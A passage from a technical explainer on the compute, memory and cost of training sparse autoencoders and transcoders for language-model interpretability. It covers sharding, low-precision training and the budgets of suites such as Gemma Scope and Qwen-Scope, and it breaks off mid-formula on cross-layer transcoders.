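| Encoder | Encoder FLOPs per token | Latent scores per token | Weights in the dictionary |
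|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 7.5 billion | 1,048,576 | 7.5 billion |
| Switch, 64 experts | 0.12 billion | 16,384 | 7.5 billion |
| KronSAE, a = b = 4 | 3.8 billion | 1,048,576 | 5.6 billion |
| Hierarchical | 0.47 billion | about 67,000 | 2.4 billion |

The Switch SAE saves the most arithmetic and needs 64 times less memory for scores, but it stores and updates as many weights as a dense SAE. KronSAE halves the encoder's size in this example and leaves the decoder at full size. It still produces a score for every latent, so selecting the largest scores takes as long as in a dense SAE. The hierarchical design needs the fewest weights because it confines its narrow latents to small subspaces. This requires the strongest assumption of the three about how concepts are arranged in the language model.

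Routing adds communication if the experts are on different accelerators. Each activation has to go to its expert's device and the reconstruction has to come back, which means transferring 14 kilobytes each way for Gemma 2 9B in 32-bit numbers. Each step takes as long as the busiest expert, so poor load balancing wastes time as well as latents. Bistras and Johnson reserved 10% spare capacity for uneven loads and treated any overflow as an error.

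The large released suites don't use routing. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders on every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the widest SAEs have about a million latents, and training used a Matryoshka loss, which measures how well nested subsets of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own. The encoder still scores every latent. The Qwen3 dictionaries from He and colleagues also use JumpReLU, while the Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope suites provide TopK SAEs, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026).

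JumpReLU's popularity is an obstacle for KronSAE in particular. In Kurochkin and colleagues' tests with 32 active latents, factorising the encoder lowered explained variance from 81.3% to 79.0% with JumpReLU, but raised it slightly with TopK, from 80.9% to 81.4%.

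## How is a dictionary too large for one accelerator trained?

Scoring fewer latents reduces arithmetic, but most designs still need to keep every weight in memory. When a dictionary doesn't fit on one accelerator, a team can split it across several. They can also reduce the memory training needs by using fewer bits per number or by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

### The memory sum

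Training with the Adam optimiser at 32-bit precision stores four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient and of its square. At 4 bytes each, these take 16 bytes per weight. An SAE has about 2dn weights, so this training state takes about 32dn bytes.

For a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B, which has a model dimension of 2,304, the state takes up 77 gigabytes (72 GiB). An Nvidia H100 has about 79 GiB of usable memory, which leaves 7 GiB for everything else. The scores for a batch of 4,096 tokens need 16 GiB at 32 bits, so the run would run out of memory on its first step.

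The figure of 16 bytes depends on the training recipe. Gao and colleagues also kept a moving average of the weights, which made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Storing this average as a fifth 32-bit number per weight would raise the memory in the example to 97 gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues set the decay rate of Adam's gradient average to zero, which makes the average equal to the current gradient. A program then doesn't need to store it separately, and the memory in the example falls to 58 gigabytes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), an overview by researchers from several organisations, reports some success with the same change but describes it as still under evaluation.

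The scores add B × n numbers for a batch of B tokens. In 16-bit precision, one copy of them takes as much memory as the whole training state when B is 16 times the model dimension, or about 57,000 tokens for Gemma 2 9B. OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens is larger than that, so the 4.4 terabytes of scores for 16 million latents would exceed the training state, which would take 1.9 terabytes at Gemma 2 9B's model dimension. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4's model dimension.)

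A program can avoid holding all the scores in memory at once by splitting the batch into micro-batches and adding up their gradients before each update. Zhuo and colleagues built batches of 32,768 tokens from four micro-batches of 8,192. Splitting the batch reduces the memory needed for scores but not for the training state. Lindsey and colleagues warn that very small micro-batches leave a GPU underused.

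### Giving each accelerator some of the latents

Tensor sharding divides the dictionary by latent. With S accelerators, each one holds n/S latents, including their encoder and decoder vectors, gradients and Adam averages. A training step then works as follows:

1. Every accelerator receives the same batch of activations.
2. Each accelerator scores its own latents.
3. The activation rule decides which latents stay active. With JumpReLU, each latent needs only its own threshold, so the accelerators don't have to communicate. TopK requires an exchange of scores.
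4. Each accelerator adds up the decoder vectors of its own active latents, which gives a partial reconstruction.
5. The accelerators sum their partial reconstructions in an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every accelerator with the total.
6. Each accelerator calculates the error and the gradients for its own latents, then updates them.

In the last step, the accelerators don't exchange weight gradients, because each holds different weights. If the encoder subtracts a trainable bias from its input, the accelerators also have to sum that bias's gradient, which has only d numbers for the whole batch.

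This arrangement also works when a team computes activations during training. In EleutherAI's implementation, which Lindsey and colleagues describe, each GPU runs the language model on different text, then shares its activations with the other GPUs so that all of them train on the same tokens.

### Why the usual alternatives fit badly

Data parallelism gives each accelerator a copy of the whole dictionary and a share of the batch. It therefore does nothing to reduce the training state on each device. After every batch, the copies also have to sum their gradients, which contain 2dn numbers. Tensor sharding sums a reconstruction of Bd numbers instead, so the exchange is smaller by a factor of

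$$\frac{2dn}{Bd} = \frac{2n}{B}$$

Consider a dictionary with a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B activations at 32 bits in batches of 4,096 tokens. Data parallelism would exchange 30 gigabytes of gradients at each step, about 512 times as much as the 59 megabytes of reconstructions that tensor sharding would exchange.

A team can combine the two by keeping several copies of the dictionary and dividing each copy among several accelerators. The table compares three ways of using 16 GPUs for this dictionary.

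| Layout | Training state per GPU | Activations each GPU receives | Reconstructions to sum | Gradients to sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 full copies | 120 GB | 4 MB | none | 30 GB |
| 4 copies, each on 4 GPUs | 30 GB | 15 MB | 15 MB | 7.5 GB |
| 1 copy on 16 GPUs | 7.5 GB | 59 MB | 59 MB | none |

The last two columns give the size of the array each GPU contributes to a sum. Scores take the same amount of memory in all three layouts because each GPU always handles a sixteenth of the token–latent pairs.

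Language-model training often uses two other methods that take advantage of a network's many layers. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different accelerators and passes batches from one to the next. An SAE has only an encoder and a decoder, so its pipeline could have at most two stages.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) stores a slice of every layer on each accelerator. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes how the accelerators gather a layer's full weights before computing it and release them afterward. The gathered layer is a small part of a network with dozens of layers, but an SAE's encoder is half of the model. With 16 million latents at Gemma 2 9B's model dimension, gathering the encoder at 32 bits would require 240 gigabytes on every accelerator. A million-latent encoder takes 15 gigabytes, which can fit, but FSDP would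 still move tens of gigabytes of weights and gradients at each step.

Gao and colleagues considered both methods inapplicable to SAEs for this reason. The lack of layers also left little computation to overlap with communication. Gao's team made a small gain by overlapping the transfer of activations to the GPUs and part of the gradient exchange with other work. Draye and colleagues likewise found FSDP a poor fit for cross-layer transcoders. In their tests, tensor sharding used far less memory per GPU than data parallelism and processed more tokens per second.

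### Finding the top k across many devices

TopK keeps the k latents with the largest scores across all accelerators, so the scores on one accelerator aren't enough to determine which of its latents to keep. Because all k might be on the same accelerator, an exact selection requires each accelerator to send its k largest scores, with their positions, to the others.

When the dictionary is split across many accelerators, this exchange can become larger than the reconstruction. If k is 32 and there are 512 shards, each token produces 16,384 candidates. These take about 98 kilobytes if each score takes 2 bytes and each position takes 4. A 16-bit reconstruction for Gemma 2 9B takes 7 kilobytes per token.

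Gao and colleagues limited the exchange with a capacity factor of 2 per shard. In mixture-of-experts models, where the term comes from, a capacity factor is a multiple of the average load. If Gao and colleagues use it the same way, a shard can submit up to twice its equal share of the k latents. With k = 128 and eight shards, the equal share is 16, so each shard sends at most 32 candidates and the total falls from 1,024 to 256. If more than 32 of a token's top latents were on one shard, the selection would lose the excess, but this should be very rare if the latents are spread randomly. With hundreds of shards, the equal share can be one latent or less, so chance clustering is more likely to push a shard over its limit.

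Lindsey and colleagues describe a version, written for cross-layer transcoders in Google's JAX framework, in which shards exchange nothing before the selection. Each shard keeps the same number of its own best latents, so all shards have the same amount of work and arrays have a fixed size. However, latents on different shards no longer compete, so a shard with many relevant latents has to discard some while another keeps weak ones. The developers had not yet determined whether any harm from this outweighed the gain in speed.

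Sparse activations also allow the decoder to be divided by coordinate. Each accelerator stores some of the d coordinates of every latent's decoder vector, and the accelerators exchange the active latents instead of summing reconstructions. This is most useful for cross-layer transcoders, whose decoders are much larger than their encoders, but it can also help at a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues report a test with 524,288 latents, k = 64 and four Nvidia A40s. This layout reached 47.8% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate, compared with 40% when both the encoder and decoder were divided by latent. A faster selection kernel raised the 47.8% to 53.8%.

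### 512 shards and very large batches

Gao and colleagues split their dictionary of 16 million latents into 512 shards of 32,768 latents each. At Gemma 2 9B's model dimension, each shard would need just under 4 gigabytes for training state and another 9 gigabytes for one 16-bit copy of its scores for 131,072 tokens. Memory alone would not require so many GPUs at that dimension, but using them also shortens the run.

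Adding shards eventually stops helping, because each has less arithmetic to do while the reconstruction stays the same size. In a common form of all-reduce, each GPU sends about twice the size of the array. The time this takes, relative to the encoder's forward multiplication, is then

$$\frac{b\,F\,S}{n\,L}$$

where b is the number of bytes per number, F the arithmetic rate of one GPU and L the bandwidth of its link to the others. Take 32,768 latents per GPU, 16-bit reconstructions and 400 trillion FLOPs per second. Over a link of 450 gigabytes per second, which is typical inside a server with eight recent GPUs, the all-reduce takes about 5% as long as the multiplication. Over a network link of 25 gigabytes per second, the two take about the same time. This agrees with Lindsey and colleagues' warning that insufficient bandwidth between servers can severely slow training once a dictionary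 outgrows one of them. Sparse kernels make the problem worse, because they shorten the arithmetic and leave the reconstruction to be summed as before.

Neither the batch size nor the model dimension appears in this ratio. Larger batches spread the overhead of once-per-step work over more tokens. This work includes starting each exchange, updating the weights and summing gradients across any copies of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe large batches as very important for reducing the overhead of parallel training. Earlier projects typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

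A larger batch means fewer updates for the same number of tokens, so it could also make learning less efficient. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that batch size had little effect on the final error of dictionaries trained to convergence with suitable settings. But it substantially affected the lowest error achievable with a fixed amount of compute, which matters for runs that stop early. Averaging gradients over the batch also made them so small that Adam's epsilon, a constant added to prevent division by zero, could distort the updates. The team set epsilon to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many runs and even lower in some of the largest.

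### When copying the dictionary is better

Tensor sharding requires sending the whole batch of activations to every accelerator, which is a drawback for narrow dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues found that with narrower dictionaries, moving activations from the host computer to the accelerators could take longer than the training step. They recommend using the least data parallelism that keeps the transfer slightly shorter than the step.

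Eight TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch to train a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At the same utilisation, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about 5.6 milliseconds. If each chip can receive 8 gigabytes per second, sending it the full batch of 59 megabytes takes 7.3 milliseconds, which is longer than the computation for the smaller dictionary but shorter than the computation for the larger one. With two copies of the smaller dictionary, each chip needs only half of the batch, so the transfer takes 3.7 milliseconds and is faster than the computation.

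Lieberum and colleagues maximized data parallelism for dictionaries with 16,384 latents and tensor sharding for every other width. Tensor sharding reduces communication. It also lets each chip reuse its smaller share of the weights across more tokens, so the chip spends less time fetching weights from memory.

### Storing fewer bits

Lower precision reduces the training state without adding accelerators. chanind-goodfire compared eleven recipes on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The main comparison used BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents, an average of 100 active latents per token and 500 million training tokens.

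The recipes lowered the precision of the weights, the multiplications or Adam's running averages (the optimiser state). They used 4-bit and 8-bit formats as well as bf16, which has nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but fewer significant digits.

The study measured reconstruction error on the first token of each sequence to find differences that averages might hide. Language models often give this token an unusually large activation, about 14 times the length of an ordinary one in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. All the dictionaries were trained without these tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma, with errors relative to 32-bit training. Memory and time come from separate measurements with 1,048,576 latents on one H100, and are given only for the recipes included in those measurements.

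| Recipe | Relative error on first tokens | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 1.00 | does not fit | – |
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per matrix | 0.98 | – | – |
| bf16 weights, 32-bit state | 0.99 | – | – |
| 8-bit multiplications, one scale per row | 1.03 | – | – |
| The same, with more precise gradients | 1.05 | – | – |
| bf16 weights, bf16 state | 1.22 | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 |
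| bf16 weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 |
| bf16 weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 |
| bf16 weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 |
| 8-bit multiplications, 8-bit integer state | 30.9 | 45.5 GiB | 0.84 |
| bf16 weights, 8-bit floating-point state | 65.7 | 45.5 GiB | 0.76 |

Low-precision weights and multiplications barely changed the error. Large errors appeared only when the optimiser state had 8 bits or fewer. The five low-precision recipes with errors up to 1.22 had one training run each, so the small differences among them mean little. The other figures are averages of three runs.

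Stochastic rounding removes most of the damage caused by ordinary rounding. If a stored number should rise by a tenth of the gap between two values that the format can represent, ordinary rounding returns it to the old value every time, so a long series of small increases has no effect. Stochastic rounding moves it up to the next value one time in ten, so the increases add up correctly on average. Small changes are common in Adam because a new squared gradient usually has a weight of only 0.001 in its running average. At a million latents, stochastic rounding made each step take 1.6% longer and used no additional memory.

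Standard tests did not detect the problem with the 8-bit integer state. In one test, simple classifiers were trained on the latents for 113 tasks and scored from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The 8-bit state lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the 0.0084 difference between two runs with identical settings. A test of whether changing latents changed Gemma's behavior as intended also found no reliable difference. On ordinary tokens, explained variance fell only from 81.5% to 80.6%. The 4-bit state measurably lowered the classification scores on both models.

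How much the 23-fold error matters depends on how the dictionary is used. Many projects exclude first tokens from training, as Lieberum and colleagues did. Zhuo and colleagues discarded any token whose activation was over 20 times the average length, because such outliers would destabilise training, and nearly all of them were first tokens. A user who ignores these positions may lose nothing, but the error could matter to anyone who hopes to capture rare and extreme internal states. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the error, because held-out tokens with smaller activations than usual came within 24% of the 32-bit error under every recipe. On Qwen, the 8-bit integer state raised the error on first tokens only 5.6-fold, although Qwen's activations were larger. With a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK on Gemma, the increase was 43-fold.

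Lindsey and colleagues also found 16-bit weights satisfactory for cross-layer transcoders, but they report that training became unstable unless Adam's state stayed at 32 bits with stochastic rounding, although 8 bits worked in some cases.

The 4-bit optimiser state takes about half the space of the 8-bit state, but its peak memory in the table is 32 GiB higher. During each update, the optimiser library expanded both running averages to 32 bits in full instead of one block at a time, and this temporary copy took 36 GiB. On an H100, 8-bit multiplications can run at twice the 16-bit peak rate, but using them with the 8-bit state made the step 5% slower. It is worth measuring what a low-precision recipe saves before relying on its theoretical savings.

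### When low precision changes the sparsity

JumpReLU dictionaries have a further problem because their thresholds are trained. chanind-goodfire found that the same sparsity penalty produced an average of 17 active latents at full precision and 70 with an 8-bit state. Stochastic rounding didn't fix this; the average was 86. The difference didn't show up in the training loss, so comparing the dictionaries' reconstruction error would mostly have reflected their different sparsity.

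The cause appeared to be rounding in the 8-bit running averages, which removed most of each threshold update. Measured per step, thresholds moved by 1.04 times the learning rate with full-precision averages but only 0.078 times with 8-bit ones, so they rose too slowly to switch latents off.

Keeping the running averages at full precision for only the thresholds largely solved the problem. In a shorter test, the dictionary ended with 27 active latents, compared with 20 when all running averages were kept at full precision and 331 when all were kept at 8 bits. Each setting was run only once, but the precaution takes little memory. A dictionary with a million latents has one threshold per latent, and the two running averages for each threshold take 8 megabytes in total at 32 bits.

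### Recomputing instead of storing

Storing the weights in bf16 and the optimizer state in 8 bits shrinks the training state from 16 bytes per weight to about 6. The largest items left in memory are then the arrays with one entry for each token-latent pair. A program normally keeps several of these from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

Recomputation discards intermediate results and calculates them again when needed. Because chanind-goodfire's program works through the latents in blocks, it needs the wide arrays for only one block at a time. The selection still covers the whole batch and all the latents, so the training objective doesn't change. With BatchTopK, splitting the batch into micro-batches would change the objective, because latents compete across all the tokens processed together.

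The table gives the effect for bf16 weights and an 8-bit state, with 4,096 tokens per step.

| Latents | Memory, ordinary step | Memory, recomputed step | Time, ordinary step | Time, recomputed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 44.6 GiB | 22.9 GiB | 0.255 s | 0.354 s |
| 786,432 | 66.8 GiB | 34.2 GiB | 0.384 s | 0.505 s |

Recomputation roughly halved the memory and made each step take 31 to 39% longer. At both widths, it saved memory equal to about five and a half copies of the 16-bit scores. Without recomputation, a step with a million latents would need about 89 GiB at this rate, more than an H100 has.

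### A million latents on one GPU

By combining the two methods, chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100, while Gemma 2 2B generated activations on the same GPU during training. Peak memory was 56.5 GiB and each step took 0.78 seconds. With recomputation but no reduction in precision, the largest dictionary that fit had 524,288 latents and used 56.3 GiB, so lowering the precision doubled the width.

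The run lasted only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens. It showed that one GPU can train a dictionary of this width, but not that the resulting latents would be good. The study tested quality only up to 524,288 latents. The 23-fold and 2-fold errors may also differ at a million latents, since errors on first tokens grew with width even at full precision.

Time is the other obstacle. At 0.78 seconds per step, the GPU processes about 5,200 tokens per second. Training on 500 million tokens, as in the precision comparison, would take 27 hours. Training on the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used at this width would take 35 days. Eight such GPUs with tensor sharding could finish the 16-billion-token run in four to five days if communication added no delay, and each would hold only an eighth of the dictionary.

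## What does a dictionary for every layer cost?

Training a dictionary with a million latents on 16 billion tokens would keep eight H100s busy for four to five days. A suite repeats runs of this kind, at various widths, throughout the model. The number of runs is

$$\text{layers} \times \text{sites per layer} \times \text{widths} \times \text{sparsity levels} \times \text{model versions}$$

For example, training dictionaries at three sites in each of a model's 42 layers, with two widths and five sparsity levels per site, takes 1,260 runs. Covering the chat version as well doubles that to 2,520.

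### How Gemma Scope reached 2,000 sets of weights

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. They covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models at two widths each, and trained SAEs for other widths or models at a few layers.

| Gemma 2 model | Every layer and site | Selected layers | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 | 7 | 163 |
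| 9B | 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 | 7 | 259 |
| 27B | none | 3 | 3 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | none | 6 | 6 |

The total of 431 matches their figure of more than 400 SAEs in the main release. For each configuration they released several SAEs with different sparsity, over 2,000 in all, or an average of four to five per configuration. They also trained transcoders for the 26 layers of the 2B model.

Published totals don't always count every sparsity level separately. Lieberum and colleagues report more than 30 million latents and hundreds of billions of parameters. These figures are consistent with counting each of the 431 configurations once, which gives about 34 million latents and 217 billion weights. All 2,000 sets, including the different sparsity levels, would contain about a trillion weights.

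### Two statements of the compute

The paper on Gemma Scope puts the compute at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The announcement by Lieberum and colleagues puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the compute for the teacher model's predictions. At six FLOPs per weight per token, the two statements agree:

- GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²².
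- Gemma 2 9B took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²², or 21% of GPT-3's total.

A third estimate adds up the training runs. Training a dictionary densely also takes six FLOPs per weight per token, because it uses 12dn FLOPs per token for 2dn weights. At the published widths and token budgets, training one set of weights for every configuration takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Multiplying by the average number of sparsity levels gives about 5.4 × 10²², roughly 85% of the stated total. The other 15% might be tuning and failed runs, but the estimate is too rough to show that, because "over 2,000" is imprecise and the sparsity levels may be unevenly distributed.

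Harvesting adds less than 2% to the suite's compute, because every dictionary at every site can use the same stored activations. For a single dictionary with 131,072 latents at layer 20, harvesting took more than half of the compute. Sparse kernels would therefore save a much larger share of the compute on a suite than on one dictionary of that width.

The wide dictionaries account for most of the compute. Nearly half of the configurations have 16,384 latents, and together they use about 4% of it. The six with a million latents use about 30%, if they have as many sparsity levels as the rest. A team can cover every layer with little compute by keeping the dictionaries narrow.

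As with a single dictionary, the suite's training compute as a fraction of the model's is the ratio of dictionary weights to model weights, times the same ratio for training tokens. This excludes harvesting. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have about 80 times as many weights as the model, but most trained on a thousandth as many tokens, so the fraction is about 8%. Longer runs for the widest dictionaries raise it to about 9%. The smaller model's dictionaries account for most of the remaining compute in the estimate.

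### The other open suites

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths, counting a transcoder as the fourth site. They used only one sparsity level because TopK sets L0 directly. A team that uses a sparsity penalty, as in Gemma Scope, usually has to try several coefficients.

Llama Scope's dictionaries have about 172 billion weights in total, so training them takes about 1 trillion FLOPs per training token. The team generated activations during training. If each of the 256 runs had used its own forward pass up to the layer it needed, generating the activations would have taken another 2.1 trillion FLOPs per token, twice as much as training the dictionaries. A single forward pass shared by all the runs would take 16 billion FLOPs per token.

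Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, increases every factor. McDougall and colleagues covered all 188 layers across five Gemma 3 models. Each layer has 12 SAEs (three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels) and eight transcoders, half of which have an extra linear connection from input to output. Four layers of each model also have a wider range of widths and sparsity levels, and there are some multi-layer dictionaries. Together, these make about 4,800 sets of weights for the base models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each set also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, which brings the total to about 9,500.

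The team replaced the linear sparsity penalty with a quadratic one:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(L_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

Here L₀* is the target number of active latents. The penalty pushes L0 towards this target whether it is too high or too low, so a run is more likely to end at a useful sparsity. This makes it practical to offer two sparsity levels at most layers, compared with four or five in the first suite.

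Google DeepMind says Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The technical paper gives neither token counts nor compute. If the team again stored activations in 32-bit precision, 110 petabytes would hold those for about 11 billion tokens at every site of all five models, so the token budgets were probably similar to those of the first suite. The parameter figure looks like another count that leaves out sparsity levels. The single-layer dictionaries for the base models have about 4.5 trillion weights with every variant included, and 1.4 trillion if each combination of layer, site and width counts once and the extra widths at selected layers are left out.

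Training those 4.5 trillion weights densely on 8 billion tokens per dictionary would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, over three times the compute for Gemma Scope. Fine-tuning for the chat models and the multi-layer dictionaries would add to this total.

Two teams at Alibaba published SAE suites for Qwen models in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including two mixture-of-experts models, but only the residual stream. It has 544 SAEs with about 253 billion weights in total. The Qwen team trained them on in-house data and did not report the token count, compute or storage.

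He and colleagues disclose more about a separate suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, which they trained on public text, using 5 billion tokens for the 1.7B model, 7 billion for the 4B model and 9 billion for the 8B model. The 1.7B model has 336 SAEs, covering three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels at each of its 28 layers. The team covered the larger models less fully, with only one width and one sparsity level for the 4B model and SAEs at only nine layers of the 8B model.

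| Suite | Language models | Sets of weights | Widths | Tokens per dictionary | Compute | Activations stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | over 2,000 | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs | about 20 PiB |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 32,000 and 128,000 | not stated | not stated | none in advance |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat | about 9,500 | 16,000 to 1 million | not stated | not stated | about 110 PB |
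| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 | 32,000 to 128,000 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | 453 | 16,000 and 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion | not stated | not stated |

Training Qwen3-Instruct SAE takes an estimated 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, based on its published settings, and shared harvesting adds about 5%. The team used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, each with a nominal peak of about 148 trillion FLOPs per second. At 40% of that rate, the final runs would take about a month.

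Dictionaries trained on a base model may also work on its instruction-tuned version without more training. Zhengfu He and colleagues tested this with the Llama Scope residual-stream dictionaries, and accuracy and sparsity held up at every layer except the last.

### Sweeps, evaluation and discarded runs

Before training the dictionaries it will release, a team has to choose a learning rate, a sparsity penalty and other settings, and repeating that search at hundreds of sites would take a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the activations at each site to the same average squared length. Without rescaling, activation lengths can differ between sites by several orders of magnitude, so a penalty that suits one layer would be far too weak or too strong for another. After tuning on several layers and sites, the team used one learning rate for every run.

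Evaluation can take very little compute or more than training, depending on the tests. For Gemma Scope's main metrics, the team ran each SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about 2 million tokens, at most a two-thousandth of the number used to train it. Testing what a dictionary is useful for takes longer. *C²R* (2026) reports that training all the SAEs in one study took 300 GPU-hours, and evaluating each finished SAE took about one GPU-hour.

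*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives the fullest breakdown of a project's compute:

| Work | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Training 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B | 84 |
| Evaluating their checkpoints | 500 to 650 |
| Repeating evaluations of four released SAEs with new random seeds | 40 |
| Training SAEs on synthetic data | under 20 |
| Evaluating the synthetic SAEs | 60 |

Including exploratory runs, the whole project took two to three times the sum, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 H100-hours. Training the 16 language-model SAEs took 3 to 6% of those hours.

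This ratio is unusually high because the project was meant to test the benchmarks. It ran six kinds of test on 244 checkpoints, most of them from partly trained SAEs, and each checkpoint took two to three H100-hours. At that rate, running the same tests once on each of Gemma Scope's 2,000 SAEs would take 4,000 to 5,300 H100-hours, or about a tenth of the compute for the suite. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because Gemma 2 9B is slower to run.

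The same study found that most benchmarks can't reliably distinguish between similar settings. It compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each trained with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A team that tunes a dictionary on those benchmarks therefore needs several training runs per setting, or it may end up choosing at random.

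Other projects report only part of their costs. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 1,000 to 1,200 hours on Nvidia H200s for the experiments in their paper, mostly for training transcoders and caching activations for tests. Their total leaves out exploratory runs.

Training an SAE end-to-end, on the model's final output, takes more compute per run. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), it took 50 hours on an A100 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary training. McDougall and colleagues used end-to-end training only as a short final stage for a few dictionaries.

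### In money

The conversion from FLOPs to dollars below keeps the earlier assumptions that a chip costs $2 per hour and sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak. Halving the speed or doubling the price would double every dollar amount calculated from a FLOP count.

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, 1.5 billion tokens | 12 | $24 |
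| The benchmark study, including exploratory runs | 1,400 to 2,600 | $2,800 to $5,100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, final runs | 1,700 | $3,400 |
| Gemma Scope | 45,000 | $90,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, single-layer dictionaries for base models | 150,000 | $300,000 |

The first two rows use reported hours, the Gemma Scope row uses the compute Google DeepMind stated, and the other two use the estimates above.

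At $20 per terabyte per month, renting storage for Gemma Scope's 20 PiB of activations would cost about $450,000 a month, five times the price of all the compute. Storage for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month. Generating new activations for each of Gemma Scope's 2,000 sets of weights, instead of storing them, would cost about $120,000, and much less if dictionaries at different sites were trained together. An outside team could therefore produce a suite the size of Gemma Scope for a few hundred thousand dollars at most, if it didn't store all the activations as Google did.

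A student with a small grant can afford a single dictionary, and a university group can afford a narrow suite for a model with a few billion parameters. But the actual GPU-hours can be far from an estimate. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes two SAEs trained on the same 80 gigabytes of text, each 64 times as wide as its model's dimension. The SAE for Qwen3-1.7B took 116 A100-hours. The SAE for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352, though it should have needed about a quarter less arithmetic. Poor scaling across GPUs may be part of the reason, since the first run used four and the second used eight.

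Suites on the scale of Gemma Scope have so far depended on a large company choosing to pay for them. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind had already made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2, which it offered as a tool for other researchers.

Published information is scarcest for the largest models. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's for GPT-4 each covered one layer, and neither company gave the compute in FLOPs or dollars. Google DeepMind gave a total for Gemma Scope but did not separate tuning and failed runs from the runs it released. None of the five suites has a published figure for staff costs, which could easily exceed the $3,400 of compute for a small suite.

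## How much more do dictionaries spanning several layers cost?

Each dictionary in a suite like Gemma Scope learns from a single layer. Many concepts persist from layer to layer, so dictionaries for neighbouring layers learn near-copies of the same latent. A dictionary that spans several layers can replace these copies with one latent, but its size rises steeply with the depth of the model. For a model with 36 layers, a cross-layer transcoder has almost ten times as many weights as a full set of single-layer transcoders of the same width.

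### One latent for many layers

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the duplication with a hypothetical model in which two concepts combine into a third over a few layers. Describing this would take 13 latents with separate SAEs but three with an ideal crosscoder.

A crosscoder reads the activations x¹ to x^L from L layers, gives each latent a single score, and reconstructs every layer from those scores:

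$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Each latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for each of the L layers it spans. The decoder vectors can point in different directions, so one latent can represent a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. In experiments on an 18-layer model, most latents' directions changed substantially across layers.

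In this version, a latent can use a late layer to reconstruct an early one, although information in the language model flows only forwards. A weakly causal crosscoder prevents this because each of its latents reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same restriction but predicts MLP outputs. If x^ℓ is the input to the MLP at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is its output, then

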